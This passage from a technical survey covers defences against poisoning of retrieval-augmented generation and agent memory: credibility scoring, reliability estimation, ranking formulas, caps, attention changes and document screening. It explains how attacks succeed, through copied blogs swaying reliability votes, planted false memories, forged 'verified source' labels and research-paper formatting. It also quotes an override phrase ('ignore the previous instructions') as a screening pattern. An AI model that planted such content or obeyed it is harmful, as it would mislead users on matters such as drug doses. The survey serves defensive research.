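α′(i) = α(i) × max(0, 1 − 0.01 × months past the relevance period)

A document's score stays the same during the relevance period, which the operator chooses. Twenty months after that period ends, the document keeps 80 percent of its score. AuthRank then adds an author term, γ(i). To compute it, AuthRank averages the scores of each author's earlier documents, then averages the results across all the document's authors. It then rescales the sum α′(i) + γ(i) so that the lowest score in the collection is 0 and the highest is 1.

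The method needs the text of the whole collection, preferably with dates and authors. A source that nobody has built on gets a low score, whether it is new and honest or planted.

Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on MS MARCO questions, each with one to five poisoned documents. The scores improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 percent in most cases. MS MARCO contains no dates or authors, so the result reflects only the inferred links.

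The threat intelligence test used about 300 excerpts and five questions about hacker groups, with ten poisoned passages for each question. One question was which country the group Cozy Bear is affiliated with, and its poisoned passages named China instead of Russia. The system answered four of the five questions correctly. For those four, the top scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 for correct sources and from 0.25 to 0.33 for poisoned ones. For the other question, the retriever found only poisoned passages, none scoring above 0.22, and the system declined to answer.

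In another test, an attacker published a blog post calling an internet domain harmless, then used the domain to spread malware. Without AuthRank, the system repeated the attacker's claim. With AuthRank, the post scored 0.05, a less relevant document ranked first, and the system replied that it didn't know.

These refusals are sensible, but a genuine first report from an unfamiliar author would look just as poorly supported. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this matters in threat intelligence, where first reports are often the most valuable, and that they didn't measure how often AuthRank suppresses them. The author term helps only if the author already has documents in the collection.

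Their tests also assume that the attacker doesn't know about AuthRank. An attacker who knew about it could publish under a respected author's name or plant a series of pages that build on one another. Jia and colleagues also found that the language model sometimes linked honest documents to poisoned ones because the poisoned ones contained many true statements. They left out negative links, which would lower a document's score when another document contradicts it, because attackers could use them to lower the scores of honest documents.

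### Reliability estimated from agreement

Truth discovery is an older problem from database research. Several sources give conflicting values for the same facts, and a program has to estimate both the correct values and the reliability of each source without any labeled answers. The program usually starts by assigning every source the same reliability. It then alternates between estimating the correct values from the reliability of the sources that give them and updating each source's reliability based on how often it gives those values.

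*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea in a system called RA-RAG, which extends a 2014 method for combining the answers of crowd workers, who label data for small payments. RA-RAG first divides the collection by source and generates questions that can check the documents' claims. If a document gives the maximum dose as 80 mg, for example, the question might be "What is the maximum dose?" For each question, RA-RAG searches every source separately, and a language model writes an answer using only that source's documents.

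RA-RAG uses two further models to process the answers. One checks whether the documents support each answer and replaces unsupported ones with "I don't know". The other uses natural-language inference (NLI), judging whether one statement follows from another, to group answers that have the same meaning but different wording.

It then estimates the reliability of N sources as follows.

1. Give every source i a weight v(i) of 1.
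2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer and accept the answer with the highest total.
3. Calculate each source's reliability, w(i), as the number of its answers that match the accepted ones divided by the number of questions it answered. Questions to which it replied "I don't know" don't count.
4. Set the new weight to v(i) = N × w(i) − 1, and repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

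The formula in step 4 widens the differences between sources. Hwang and colleagues give an example with six sources and a question about when a television series returned. Two sources gave the wrong year, one gave the right year, and the other three had no answer. The source with the right year had an estimated reliability of 0.89, which gives a weight of 4.34. The two with the wrong year had 0.26 and 0.32, which give a combined weight of 1.48, so the right answer won even though fewer sources gave it.

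For each question, RA-RAG goes through the sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with a relevant answer, and those four take part in the weighted vote. Checking for relevance matters because a very reliable source may have nothing on the subject. With 1,000 sources, accuracy was 0.768 with the check and 0.689 when the system took the four most reliable sources without it. Consulting all 1,000 would have raised accuracy only to 0.780 and required processing over 100 times as much text.

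Most of the experiments used artificial sources built from standard question sets. Each source had documents for about 60 percent of the questions and its own probability of being right. RA-RAG estimated each source's reliability from 200 questions and answered another 1,400. With four to nine sources of varying reliability, it consistently beat ordinary RAG and an equally weighted vote, and came close to a version given each source's true reliability. In a harder test, honest sources were right 90 percent of the time and adversarial sources 10 percent. The equally weighted vote became much less accurate once more than four of the nine sources were adversarial, whereas RA-RAG remained accurate.

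Hwang and colleagues also estimated how often two politicians and one account on X made true statements by having RA-RAG judge each claim using Google News. They took the actual rates from their own checks and fact-checkers' verdicts.

| Source | Statements | Estimated share true | Actual share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| X account sharing breaking news | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

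The estimates ranked the three sources correctly, but the estimate for the X account was too low. RA-RAG judged only about 80 percent of the account's posts correctly, compared with over 90 percent of the politicians' claims, because recent news had fewer other reports to confirm it. Hwang and colleagues expect the same difficulty with specialised subjects.

A new source has no track record. If it answers none of the checking questions, the formula in step 3 divides by zero, so the operator has to choose a starting score by hand. If it answers just one and matches the accepted answer, its estimated reliability is a perfect 1. Reliability can also change faster than the estimates. Hwang and colleagues mention a hacked account, whose new false posts would benefit from its old score until the next update.

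### How copies defeat the estimate

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are independent. Suppose the system has three honest sources (a government guideline, a news site and a forum) and four questions about the doses of different drugs. The guideline is right on all four, the news site gets the third wrong, and the forum gets the fourth wrong. At least two sources are right on every question, so RA-RAG accepts the correct answer each time in the first round. The guideline's reliability is 1, and the other two have 0.75.

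Now the attacker posts the same false blog on four websites, with a different wrong dose for every drug. RA-RAG treats the websites as four separate sources, so the false answer gets four votes on each question. The correct answer gets at most three, so the false answer wins all four questions.

| Source | Reliability without the copies | Weight without the copies | Reliability with the copies | Weight with the copies |
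|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government guideline | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −1 |
| News site | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.00 | −1 |
| Forum | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.00 | −1 |
| Each copy of the blog | – | – | 1.00 | 6 |

Further rounds only reinforce the mistake. On the first question, the false answer now has a total weight of 24 and the correct one has −3. When a patient asks about a dose, the four copies are also the four sources rated most reliable, so RA-RAG uses no others.

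A more careful attacker would make the copies correct on the first three questions and put a false dose only in the fourth. The copies would again reach a reliability of 1, and the guideline would fall to 0.75 because it differs from them on one question. Checking more questions wouldn't help much, since the attacker could make the copies correct on all of those too.

If the system counted the four websites as one source, it would choose the correct answer to every question and the blog's reliability would be zero. In Louck's tests on agent memory, counting sources with the same owner as one source also stopped the attacks. It is hard to tell which sources should be counted as one, but shared ownership, identical text and identical unusual mistakes are clues. Some screening models look for repeated evidence among the documents retrieved for one question, but by then the copies may already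 have distorted the reliability scores.

The best-known real case of manufactured volume is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that republish much the same material in many languages. NewsGuard, which audits chatbots and rates news sites, has reported that chatbots repeat the network's false claims, and it regards the network's enormous output as an attempt to influence them. Other researchers attribute chatbots' citations of the network mainly to gaps in the available information. On an obscure claim, the network's pages may be almost the only ones that match the question, so a chatbot that searches the web will find them however many copies exist.

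The two explanations call for different defences. Treating the network as one source removes the advantage of volume. But where reliable sources have written nothing on a subject, the network is still the only source available, so any score based on agreement will favour its claims. The system can then avoid repeating them only by refusing to answer or by using a score that doesn't depend on agreement.

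### Scores learned from links and text

Experts have rated thousands of the web's tens of millions of sites, and a trained model can try to predict ratings for the rest. *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (2024) trained such a model on the combined scores of Lin and colleagues. For each rated site, it collected the ten sites that link to it most and used 23 measurements of each site in the resulting graph. The approach also uses social media data. Yang and Menczer (*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, 2023) cite an accuracy of 81.9 percent for it in separating reliable from unreliable sites.

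*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) works on a much larger scale. It uses Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to build monthly graphs of the links between websites. The December 2024 graph has 45.0 million sites and about a billion links. A graph neural network describes each site using information from the sites it is linked to, and a separate model turns the site's text into an embedding. A small neural network combines the two to predict the site's credibility.

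Kondrup and colleagues trained the system on 60 percent of the sites that Lin and colleagues had scored, used 20 percent to tune it, and tested it on the rest. The errors below are on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every site | 0.167 | 0.546 |
| Language model given the site's name | 0.162 | 0.765 |
| Language model with web search | 0.158 | 0.719 |
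| Links only | 0.128 | 0.763 |
| Text only | 0.118 | 0.506 |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 0.611 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 | 0.515 |

An average error of 0.107 is about the difference between the Washington Post (0.82) and the Huffington Post (0.72) in the combined ratings. The largest error is slightly more than the difference between Reuters (1.00) and Fox News (0.53). The scores are therefore good enough to help rank documents, but a system that used them to remove documents would sometimes badly misjudge a site.

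The model can score sites that no expert has rated, if they are on its map of links. Kondrup and colleagues removed sites with fewer than three links, so a new or isolated site may have no score. The links also change quickly, and only 19 percent appeared in all three months studied. When a model that used only links was moved from October's map to November's, its accuracy in a separate test of credible versus non-credible sites fell from 73.0 to 47.5 percent, no better than guessing. Accuracy barely changed for a model that also used text, from 81.4 to 81.2 percent.

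That separate test used 662,575 sites labeled either credible or not, and the best version reached 85 percent accuracy. But about 98 percent of the labels came from lists used to detect phishing, where a site imitates another to steal passwords. Phishing sites and sincere but unreliable health blogs lack credibility for very different reasons. A model trained only on the misinformation labels scored 47.1 percent on the full test set, below the 53 percent from giving every site the same label. An operator should therefore check what a ready-made "credibility" score was trained to predict before applying it to medical pages.

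Learned scores also reflect the raters' judgement, including any political bias. An attacker can influence both kinds of input by acquiring links from other sites and imitating the text of credible ones.

### Asking a language model

The easiest way to get a credibility score is to ask a language model for one. Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a rating between 0 and 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. The models' ratings correlated strongly with one another (average rank correlation 0.79) but only moderately with those of human experts (0.50). Averaging several models' ratings is therefore a weaker check than it might seem, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

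Each company's larger models more often declined to rate a site, usually an unpopular one, while its smaller models made more errors. Only 41 percent of the sites got a rating from all nine models. In one error, five models mistook aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A medical system would be better off with no score than with a confident score for the wrong organisation.

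Newer models have the same problem with unfamiliar sites. Kondrup and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini declined to rate 20 to 40 percent of sites when given only their names. Web search reduced that share to about 5 percent, but as the table above shows, it hardly improved the ratings.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (*Decoding AI Judgment*, 2025) asked three models from 2024 to label 2,302 news sites as reliable or unreliable, and also gave them the text of each site's homepage. They then compared the models' labels with NewsGuard's ratings. The models recognised 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly labelled 33 percent of the reliable sites unreliable, and a screen with that false-positive rate would remove a third of good sources.

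The models' classifications also differed most for sites of medium credibility, where a score would be most useful. They matched MBFC's ratings for over 90 percent of the sites it rates as high or low in credibility. But of the sites it rates as medium, GPT-4o mini classified 75 percent as unreliable, Llama 3.1 66 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half.

Both studies found political bias. Yang and Menczer report that all nine models favoured liberal sources by default. Telling a model to identify as a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings towards sources with matching politics, so a line in the prompt can change the scores for a whole collection. In the tests by Loru and colleagues, all three models rejected reliable right-leaning sites substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Reliability here is based on NewsGuard's ratings, so the comparison depends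 on NewsGuard's neutrality.

Loru and colleagues asked the models to explain their ratings in keywords. The models often gave "local news", "neutral language" and "transparency" for reliable sites, and "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. An attacker can supply all the favourable signs by writing a sober-looking homepage with a corrections policy. A rating based on the site's name is harder to influence this way, but if the model has never encountered the site, the best it can do is return −1.

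## Using credibility scores in ranking and in the prompt

Once its documents have credibility scores, a retrieval system has to weigh those scores against similarity. It can use the scores to decide which documents enter the prompt, or it can give the language model all the documents and try to make it rely less on the ones with low scores.

| Method | How it uses the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
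| Hard filter | Removes every document below a threshold | Loses true documents from low-rated sources |
| Product | Multiplies similarity by the score | A false label lifts a document straight to the top |
| Weighted sum | Adds similarity and score, each with its own weight | A small weight has no effect, and a large one works like a filter |
| Cap | Limits how many untrusted documents may enter the prompt | Poisoned documents can take all the permitted places |
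| Label in the prompt | Shows the model each document's source or score | The model may ignore a true label or believe a false one |
| Altered attention | Weakens the influence of low-scored text inside the model | Needs access to the model's internals |

### Filters and products

Under the hand-set priors of Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, the government guideline in the dose example scores 0.90, the news report 0.75, the planted blog page 0.50 and the forum post 0.40. A hard filter with a threshold of 0.60 removes the planted page, but it also removes the forum post, which gives the right dose. No threshold can remove the planted page and keep the forum post, because the forum post scores lower.

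The product rule keeps every document but multiplies its similarity by its prior.

| Document | Dose it gives | Similarity | Prior | Product | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government guideline | 40 mg | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1 |
| News report | 40 mg | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 2 |
| Planted blog page | 80 mg (false) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Forum post | 40 mg | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 4 |

The guideline rises from last place to first, and the planted page falls from first to third. The prompt has room for three documents, so it still includes the planted page, and the forum post drops out. With or without the rule, the model reads one false document and two correct ones. Replacing the forum post with the guideline helps only if the model gives a guideline more weight than a forum post.

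How well the rule protects a trusted document depends on the ratio of the priors. To outrank a government page, a blog page has to be 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 times as similar to the question. Against this guideline, it would need a similarity of 1.08, which is impossible because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. If the guideline's similarity were 0.45, the planted page would need only 0.81 and would easily outrank it.

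An attacker who gets the planted page falsely labelled as a government page needs none of this. The page then scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and leads by a wide margin.

The rule also does harm when the only correct source has a low rating. Suppose the regulator lowered the maximum dose yesterday, and so far only a pharmacist on the forum has reported it. The forum post scores 0.25 and drops out of the prompt. Even if it matched the question perfectly, it would score 0.40, still below the planted page.

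### The margin of a weighted sum

Many systems add the two numbers instead of multiplying them:

score(d) = w_s × s(q, d) + w_t × τ(d)

Here s(q, d) is the similarity score, τ(d) is the source's prior, and w_s and w_t are weights that the operator chooses. Take a trusted document T and an untrusted document U. The trusted one ranks higher when

w_s × s(T) + w_t × τ(T) > w_s × s(U) + w_t × τ(U)

Moving the similarities to one side and dividing by w_s gives

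s(U) − s(T) < w_t × (τ(T) − τ(U)) / w_s

The left side is the attacker's similarity advantage, and the right side is the margin. Trusted content ranks higher as long as the advantage is smaller than the margin. The formula comes from the preprint *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026). The sentence that introduces it there reverses the inequality, so that the untrusted item leads when its advantage is below the margin, but the caption of the accompanying figure is correct.

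In the dose example, the planted page has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 over the guideline, and their priors differ by 0.40. The table uses two pairs of weights that Karunanidhi tested.

| Document | Score with w_s = 0.60, w_t = 0.15 | Score with w_s = 0.45, w_t = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Government guideline | 0.495 | 0.585 |
| News report | 0.503 | 0.555 |
| Planted blog page | 0.615 | 0.580 |
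| Forum post | 0.432 | 0.419 |
| Margin between guideline and blog | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The planted page still ranks above the guideline with the smaller trust weight, but with the larger one the guideline scores 0.005 higher. If the attacker reworded the page and raised its similarity from 0.90 to 0.92, the page would rank above the guideline again. An operator can do this calculation before choosing the weights, but has to know how large an advantage an attacker can achieve.

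### What happened in an agent's memory

Karunanidhi measured that advantage in Aegis, an open-source memory system for AI agents. Karunanidhi's company, Quantify Labs, makes Aegis, but most of the findings are unflattering to the system.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 chat sessions. Aegis stores each exchange between user and assistant as a separate memory. For each question, it retrieves the 15 highest-scoring memories, and a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) has to answer from those alone or reply that it doesn't know.

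For each of 120 questions, another model wrote a plausible false answer and three short exchanges that stated it. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted exchange gives the number as 15. The exchanges reused the wording of the question but contained no instructions, and nobody tuned them against the retriever. These 360 false memories made up 1.2 percent of the collection, and the system's content screen blocked none of them.

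Aegis gives untrusted channels a prior of 0 and the user's own conversations a prior of 0.7. The planted memories were all untrusted and the genuine ones all came from conversations, so their priors differed by 0.7. With Aegis's default weights, the margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. This was smaller than the planted memories' advantage of 0.32, so the defence could hardly have worked. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight, which increased the margin to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544.

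| Set-up | Accuracy | Planted share of retrieved memories | Questions with a planted memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, raised weights | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The difference between 0.300 and 0.317 is well within chance (p = 0.80). The raised weights did help, but recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. Without a defence, 20 percent of the 15 retrieved memories were planted, so all three planted memories reached the model for every question. With the raised weights, an average of 1.3 still did. To enter the prompt, a planted memory only has to outrank the fifteenth-best genuine one, which is probably much less similar to the question than the best one.

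This test made the defence look better in one respect, because every untrusted memory was false, so Karunanidhi built two more collections in which some true memories were also untrusted.

In one of them, 18.7 percent of the collection was honest but untrusted, alongside the same planted memories. The raised weights increased accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. However, none of the honest untrusted memories contained an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions, and Karunanidhi therefore calls 0.700 an upper bound. Distractions do matter in this system, since accuracy on questions that combine several sessions fell from 0.742 to 0.613 when the model received 50 memories instead of 15. But the honest untrusted memories had filled just under 7 percent of the retrieved places, so they may not explain the whole difference from the earlier 0.475.

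The other collection had no planted memories, but the exchanges containing the true answers were untrusted. Accuracy was 0.858 without the trust term. With the raised weights it was 0.042, because the system retrieved the evidence for none of the 120 questions. The model declined to answer in 96 percent of its replies, which is at least better than giving a false answer.

This collapse happened because the raised weights take 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 off every untrusted memory's score, while similarity can add at most 0.45. To outrank a genuine conversation with a similarity of 0.50, an untrusted memory would need a similarity of 1.04, which is above the maximum of 1. A collection of about 250 exchanges on related subjects nearly always has enough such conversations to fill the prompt. The same weights let in 44 percent of the false memories in the main test but none of the true evidence in this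 one, because whoever planted the false memories had copied the wording of the questions.

Few real systems would have all their evidence in untrusted channels. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a system with 10 percent of its evidence in untrusted channels would fail to answer about 10 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer. An attacker could also cause such losses by arranging for true information to arrive only through an untrusted channel.

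Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight is usable in a sum of this kind, because any weight large enough to stop the attacker also shuts out honest untrusted content. The evidence is too limited to support this, since it covers only two settings, one embedding model and one memory system. Karunanidhi tested nothing between the two settings, where a trust weight of 0.28, with the similarity weight still at 0.60, would have given a margin of 0.327, just above the attacker's advantage of 0.32. But that setting would still rank honest untrusted evidence below every trusted memory within 0.327 of it, and a better attacker could increase the advantage.

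### Capping the number of untrusted documents

Karunanidhi instead proposes capping untrusted documents at a fixed share of the prompt, whatever their scores. Karunanidhi argues that an attacker can't get past the cap by writing more similar text, and that the cap doesn't reduce honest untrusted evidence to zero. Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested such a cap, but a small calculation shows that it can still exclude all the honest untrusted evidence.

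Suppose the prompt has room for 15 documents, at most three of them untrusted. The collection contains 20 trusted documents on the subject, with similarities between 0.40 and 0.58. The answer appears only in an honest untrusted document with a similarity of 0.60. The attacker plants documents with a similarity of 0.92.

| Planted documents | Planted in the prompt, no cap | Planted in the prompt, cap of three | Honest answer in the prompt, no cap | Honest answer in the prompt, cap of three |
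|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 15 | 15 | 3 | No | No |

The cap limits a flood well, keeping 12 places for trusted documents when 15 planted ones would otherwise have taken them all. But the honest document has to compete with the planted ones for the three untrusted places, and it is left out as soon as the attacker fills them. With three or ten planted documents, the cap therefore excludes a true answer that the model would otherwise have seen.

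A cap works best when trusted sources contain the answer and the attack depends on volume. Against PoisonedRAG's five passages, a cap of one would have left four of the five places in the prompt for other documents. A cap does little against CorruptRAG, which needs only one document. In Karunanidhi's own test, a cap of 20 percent would have changed nothing, because the three planted memories took exactly 20 percent of the places.

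### Training a model to use labels

The other approach is to let doubtful documents into the prompt and tell the model how credible each one is. In 2024, language models often made poor use of this information. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced credibility-aware generation (CAG), which trains models to use it better.

Pan and colleagues' system puts a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each document. It starts from how well the document matches the question, lowers that level if the document is old, and caps the result at the source's reliability, so a recent, relevant article from an unreliable source is labelled low. To make training data, they labelled the documents in about 15,000 existing examples and had GPT-3.5 write explanations that went through the documents by credibility before reaching the known answer. They then trained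 small open models to produce such explanations.

One test used 480 news quiz questions with four options each. In the hardest version, three out of four documents were fake articles that supported a wrong option. The figures are the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1 | 40.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4 | 22.7 |
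| Llama 2 70B | 43.0 | 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| Llama 2 7B with CAG training | – | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 13B with CAG training | – | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B with CAG training | – | 61.3 |

Guessing would give 25 percent, so the smaller Llama models did no better than chance with labels, and the labels made the largest one worse. ChatGPT improved a lot with labels. The trained models did best, even though their training labels reflected only relevance, so they had learned to follow a credibility label regardless of what it was based on. They would presumably follow a wrong label too, but in this test every fake article had a low source rating.

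Pan and colleagues also compared CAG with discarding the documents labelled low-credibility. Their trained 7B model did better than untrained models that received only the remaining documents. They attribute this to useful information in the discarded documents, but the comparison doesn't separate that from the effect of training.

### Changing the model's attention

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, found a way to apply scores without training the model or relying on it to understand a label. As a language model writes each word, components called attention heads give a weight to every earlier piece of text, and the weights in each head add up to 1. A higher weight generally means more influence on the next word. CrAM multiplies the weights on each document by a rescaled credibility score,

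(s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

and then adjusts all the weights so that they again add up to 1. The question and the instructions keep a multiplier of 1.

The rescaling gives the lowest-scoring document zero in the altered heads, however high its score is. With the priors from the dose example, the guideline gets 1, the news report 0.70, the planted page 0.20 and the forum post 0. So the planted page keeps some influence in these heads, while the correct forum post has none. If the system retrieved only two documents, with scores of 0.90 and 0.89, the second would get zero. If all the scores were equal, the formula would divide by zero, so an operator would have to handle that case separately.

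CrAM alters only some of the attention heads. To choose them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions, each with a false document and the wrong answer it supported. They set the false document's weight to zero in one head at a time and measured how much less likely the wrong answer became. They chose the heads that made the most difference, and used another 100 questions to decide how many to alter. When CrAM altered every head of Llama 3 8B, the share of correct answers on Natural Questions fell from 36.9 to 22.4 percent.

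In the main test, each model received four Wikipedia passages and one false article written by GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly matched the correct one. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions. In the "Perfect scores" column, the researchers gave every true passage a 10 and every false one a 1. In the other columns, GPT-3.5 assigned the scores.

| Method | Natural Questions, perfect scores | Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scores | TriviaQA, perfect scores | TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 scores |
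|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false article | 33.1 | 33.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| False article, no defence | 16.0 | 16.0 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Score shown in the prompt | 29.9 | 24.2 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Low-scored documents removed | – | 26.6 | – | 57.7 |
| CrAM | 36.9 | 30.7 | 64.4 | 62.2 |

With perfect credibility scores, CrAM did slightly better than the same model did with no false articles. Deng and colleagues think some of the false articles gave the model a hint by naming the right answer while denying it, as in a claim that Einstein rather than Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. An attacker could write false articles that don't mention the right answer.

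With imperfect scores, the realistic case, CrAM outperformed removing low-scored documents by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points on all three models tested. This gain is modest, and CrAM requires changing the model's internals, so it can't be used with commercial models available only through an online service. Most of the benefit came from having credibility scores at all, and simply filtering documents by score achieved much of it.

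### Media background in fact-checking

Fact-checking is a good test of source information because the retrieved pages often contradict one another. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and refuting pages, as judged by GPT-4. They took descriptions of the sources from MBFC, which rates news sites, and used them to filter documents, to rank documents by a weighted sum of relevance and credibility, and to annotate each passage in the prompt.

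Of the 611 claims, 486 were false, so a program that rejected every claim would be right 79.5 percent of the time. Ge and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which averages performance on true and false claims. The same program would have a macro-F1 of 44.

| Use of source information | Llama 3.1, accuracy | Llama 3.1, macro-F1 | Mistral, accuracy | Mistral, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
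| None | 71.4 | 66.1 | 77.6 | 70.8 |
| Filter | 71.5 | 66.3 | 77.7 | 71.0 |
| Weighted sum in ranking | 67.8 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 67.8 |
| Description in the prompt | 73.2 | 68.0 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.6 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 71.5 |
| Description in the prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | 78.1 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 73.9 |

The filter made almost no difference, and ranking by credibility lowered both measures. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible sources often don't have the most relevant evidence, so the weighted sum replaces useful passages with reputable ones that don't settle the claim. Turning a description into a single number also loses detail. A model that reads the description can use the fact that a site is, for example, reliable on sport but not on politics.

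Putting source descriptions in the prompt worked best, but the gains were only about two percentage points. For Llama 3.1, asking the model to reason step by step helped more, and adding descriptions too hardly changed the result. The paper's text mentions a ten-point improvement in Llama's macro-F1, but the published results don't show it. Descriptions that a language model wrote for sources missing from MBFC brought no clear further benefit.

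Using credibility in ranking may still help on other tasks. These results come from claims on which sources were known to disagree, and nobody had written the false pages to match the search. Plausible poisoned pages rank highly because they are similar to the query, so credibility scores have more ranking errors to correct.

### Whether models follow source labels

More recent models do respond to labels. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, place or product. The sources were invented too, so the models couldn't draw on anything from training. For each of 7,440 pairs, the researchers measured the probability that a model would choose table A without source labels, then with them. The difference is the model's source preference:

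preference = P(A, with labels) − P(A, without labels)

Overall, the models preferred government agencies as sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All 13 models preferred a table with any source to one marked as having no source, and 11 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also preferred popular newspapers and accounts with many followers to obscure ones.

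This order no longer held when a table from the weaker source appeared twice. All the models favoured two copies of a table from two social media accounts over one conflicting table from a government agency. They did the same when both copies came from one account, so the cause was repetition rather than a majority. When the researchers showed the social media table only once and listed both accounts above it, the models favoured the government table.

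That suggests merging matching passages and listing their sources together as a precaution. This is easy with identical tables, but harder with attacks such as PoisonedRAG, whose passages make the same false claim in different words. Instructing models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Extra training worked better. For Gemma 3 4B, combining it with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by 78 percent when government and social media sources disagreed. All these tests used multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, so the results might differ for longer answers.

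Models also have their own preferences among real sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), presented at ICLR, reports that models' choice of news stories depended largely on the outlet rather than the content. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 AI agents searching for items such as products, hotels and research papers. When an item from a preferred source met one fewer requirement than its rival, the agent still chose it about two-thirds of the time. Relabelling an item with a preferred source made agents choose it more often, and hiding the source weakened the effect. An operator who shows a model the name of a famous newspaper may therefore be adding the model's own preference to the credibility score. A neutral label, such as "established news", might avoid some of this.

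Since models respond to labels, false labels can mislead them. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that a "verified source" supported a particular wrong answer. In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note overturned between 45 and 88 percent of the answers that had been right without it. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it. In the five open models, the "verified source" note had the most effect and a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer had the least. In most of the eight models, the note also caused more errors than a user who claimed to be an expert.

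An attacker can copy the wording of a credibility label onto a planted page, so a system that shows labels to the model should write them itself and keep them clearly separate from the document's text. Even then, a document's format can influence the model more than its source does, and an attacker can imitate the format of a research paper without forging any label. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of language models and research agents, which search for material and write reports. They adopted false conclusions in 61.0 percent of cases when the source had high authority and 46.2 percent when it had low authority. Format made a bigger difference, with rates of 61.0 percent for false material presented as a research paper and 37.5 percent for a social media post.

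Kumar and Chopra also tried to weaken the effect inside the open models. They compared a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, with and without an endorsement, and so found a direction v that represents the endorsement. They then removed that component from each activation h:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Removing the direction cut Qwen3.5's agreement with the wrong source from 42.7 to 5.2 percent. It worked less well for GPT-OSS (59.9 to 44.0 percent) and hardly at all for Gemma-4 (58.7 to 55.8 percent). Removing a similar direction also helped when the endorsement appeared in a block of retrieved documents, though the experiment didn't use an actual retrieval system.

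They didn't test whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source. A model that ignored every source would pass a test containing only false endorsements but be useless for retrieval. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, proposes a fairer test in which the model answers the same question with a verified update and with a plausible false one. The test also varies the source separately from how persuasively the text is written. In the dose example, the model should accept a new maximum dose from the ministry and reject the same claim from the blog.

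## Screening documents with fixed rules and statistics

Screening keeps a doubtful document from reaching the model, whereas ranking by source can only move it down the list. The simplest screens apply written rules or calculate statistics, sometimes from the embeddings of a ready-made encoder. They don't need examples of poisoned documents or a model trained to judge whether a text is true. Some check each document separately, and others compare all the documents retrieved for a question.

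### Checks on a single document

| Check | What the screen computes | Assumption about poison | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | Whether the text contains phrases such as "ignore the previous instructions" | Poison gives the model orders | A page that only states a false dose |
| Perplexity | How badly a language model predicts the words | Poison is garbled | Fluent text written by a language model |
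| Duplicates | Whether the hash or embedding nearly matches another document's | The attacker plants copies | Five passages that make one claim in different words |
| Overlap with the question | How closely the text matches the question | Poison matches it unusually well | An honest page of frequently asked questions |
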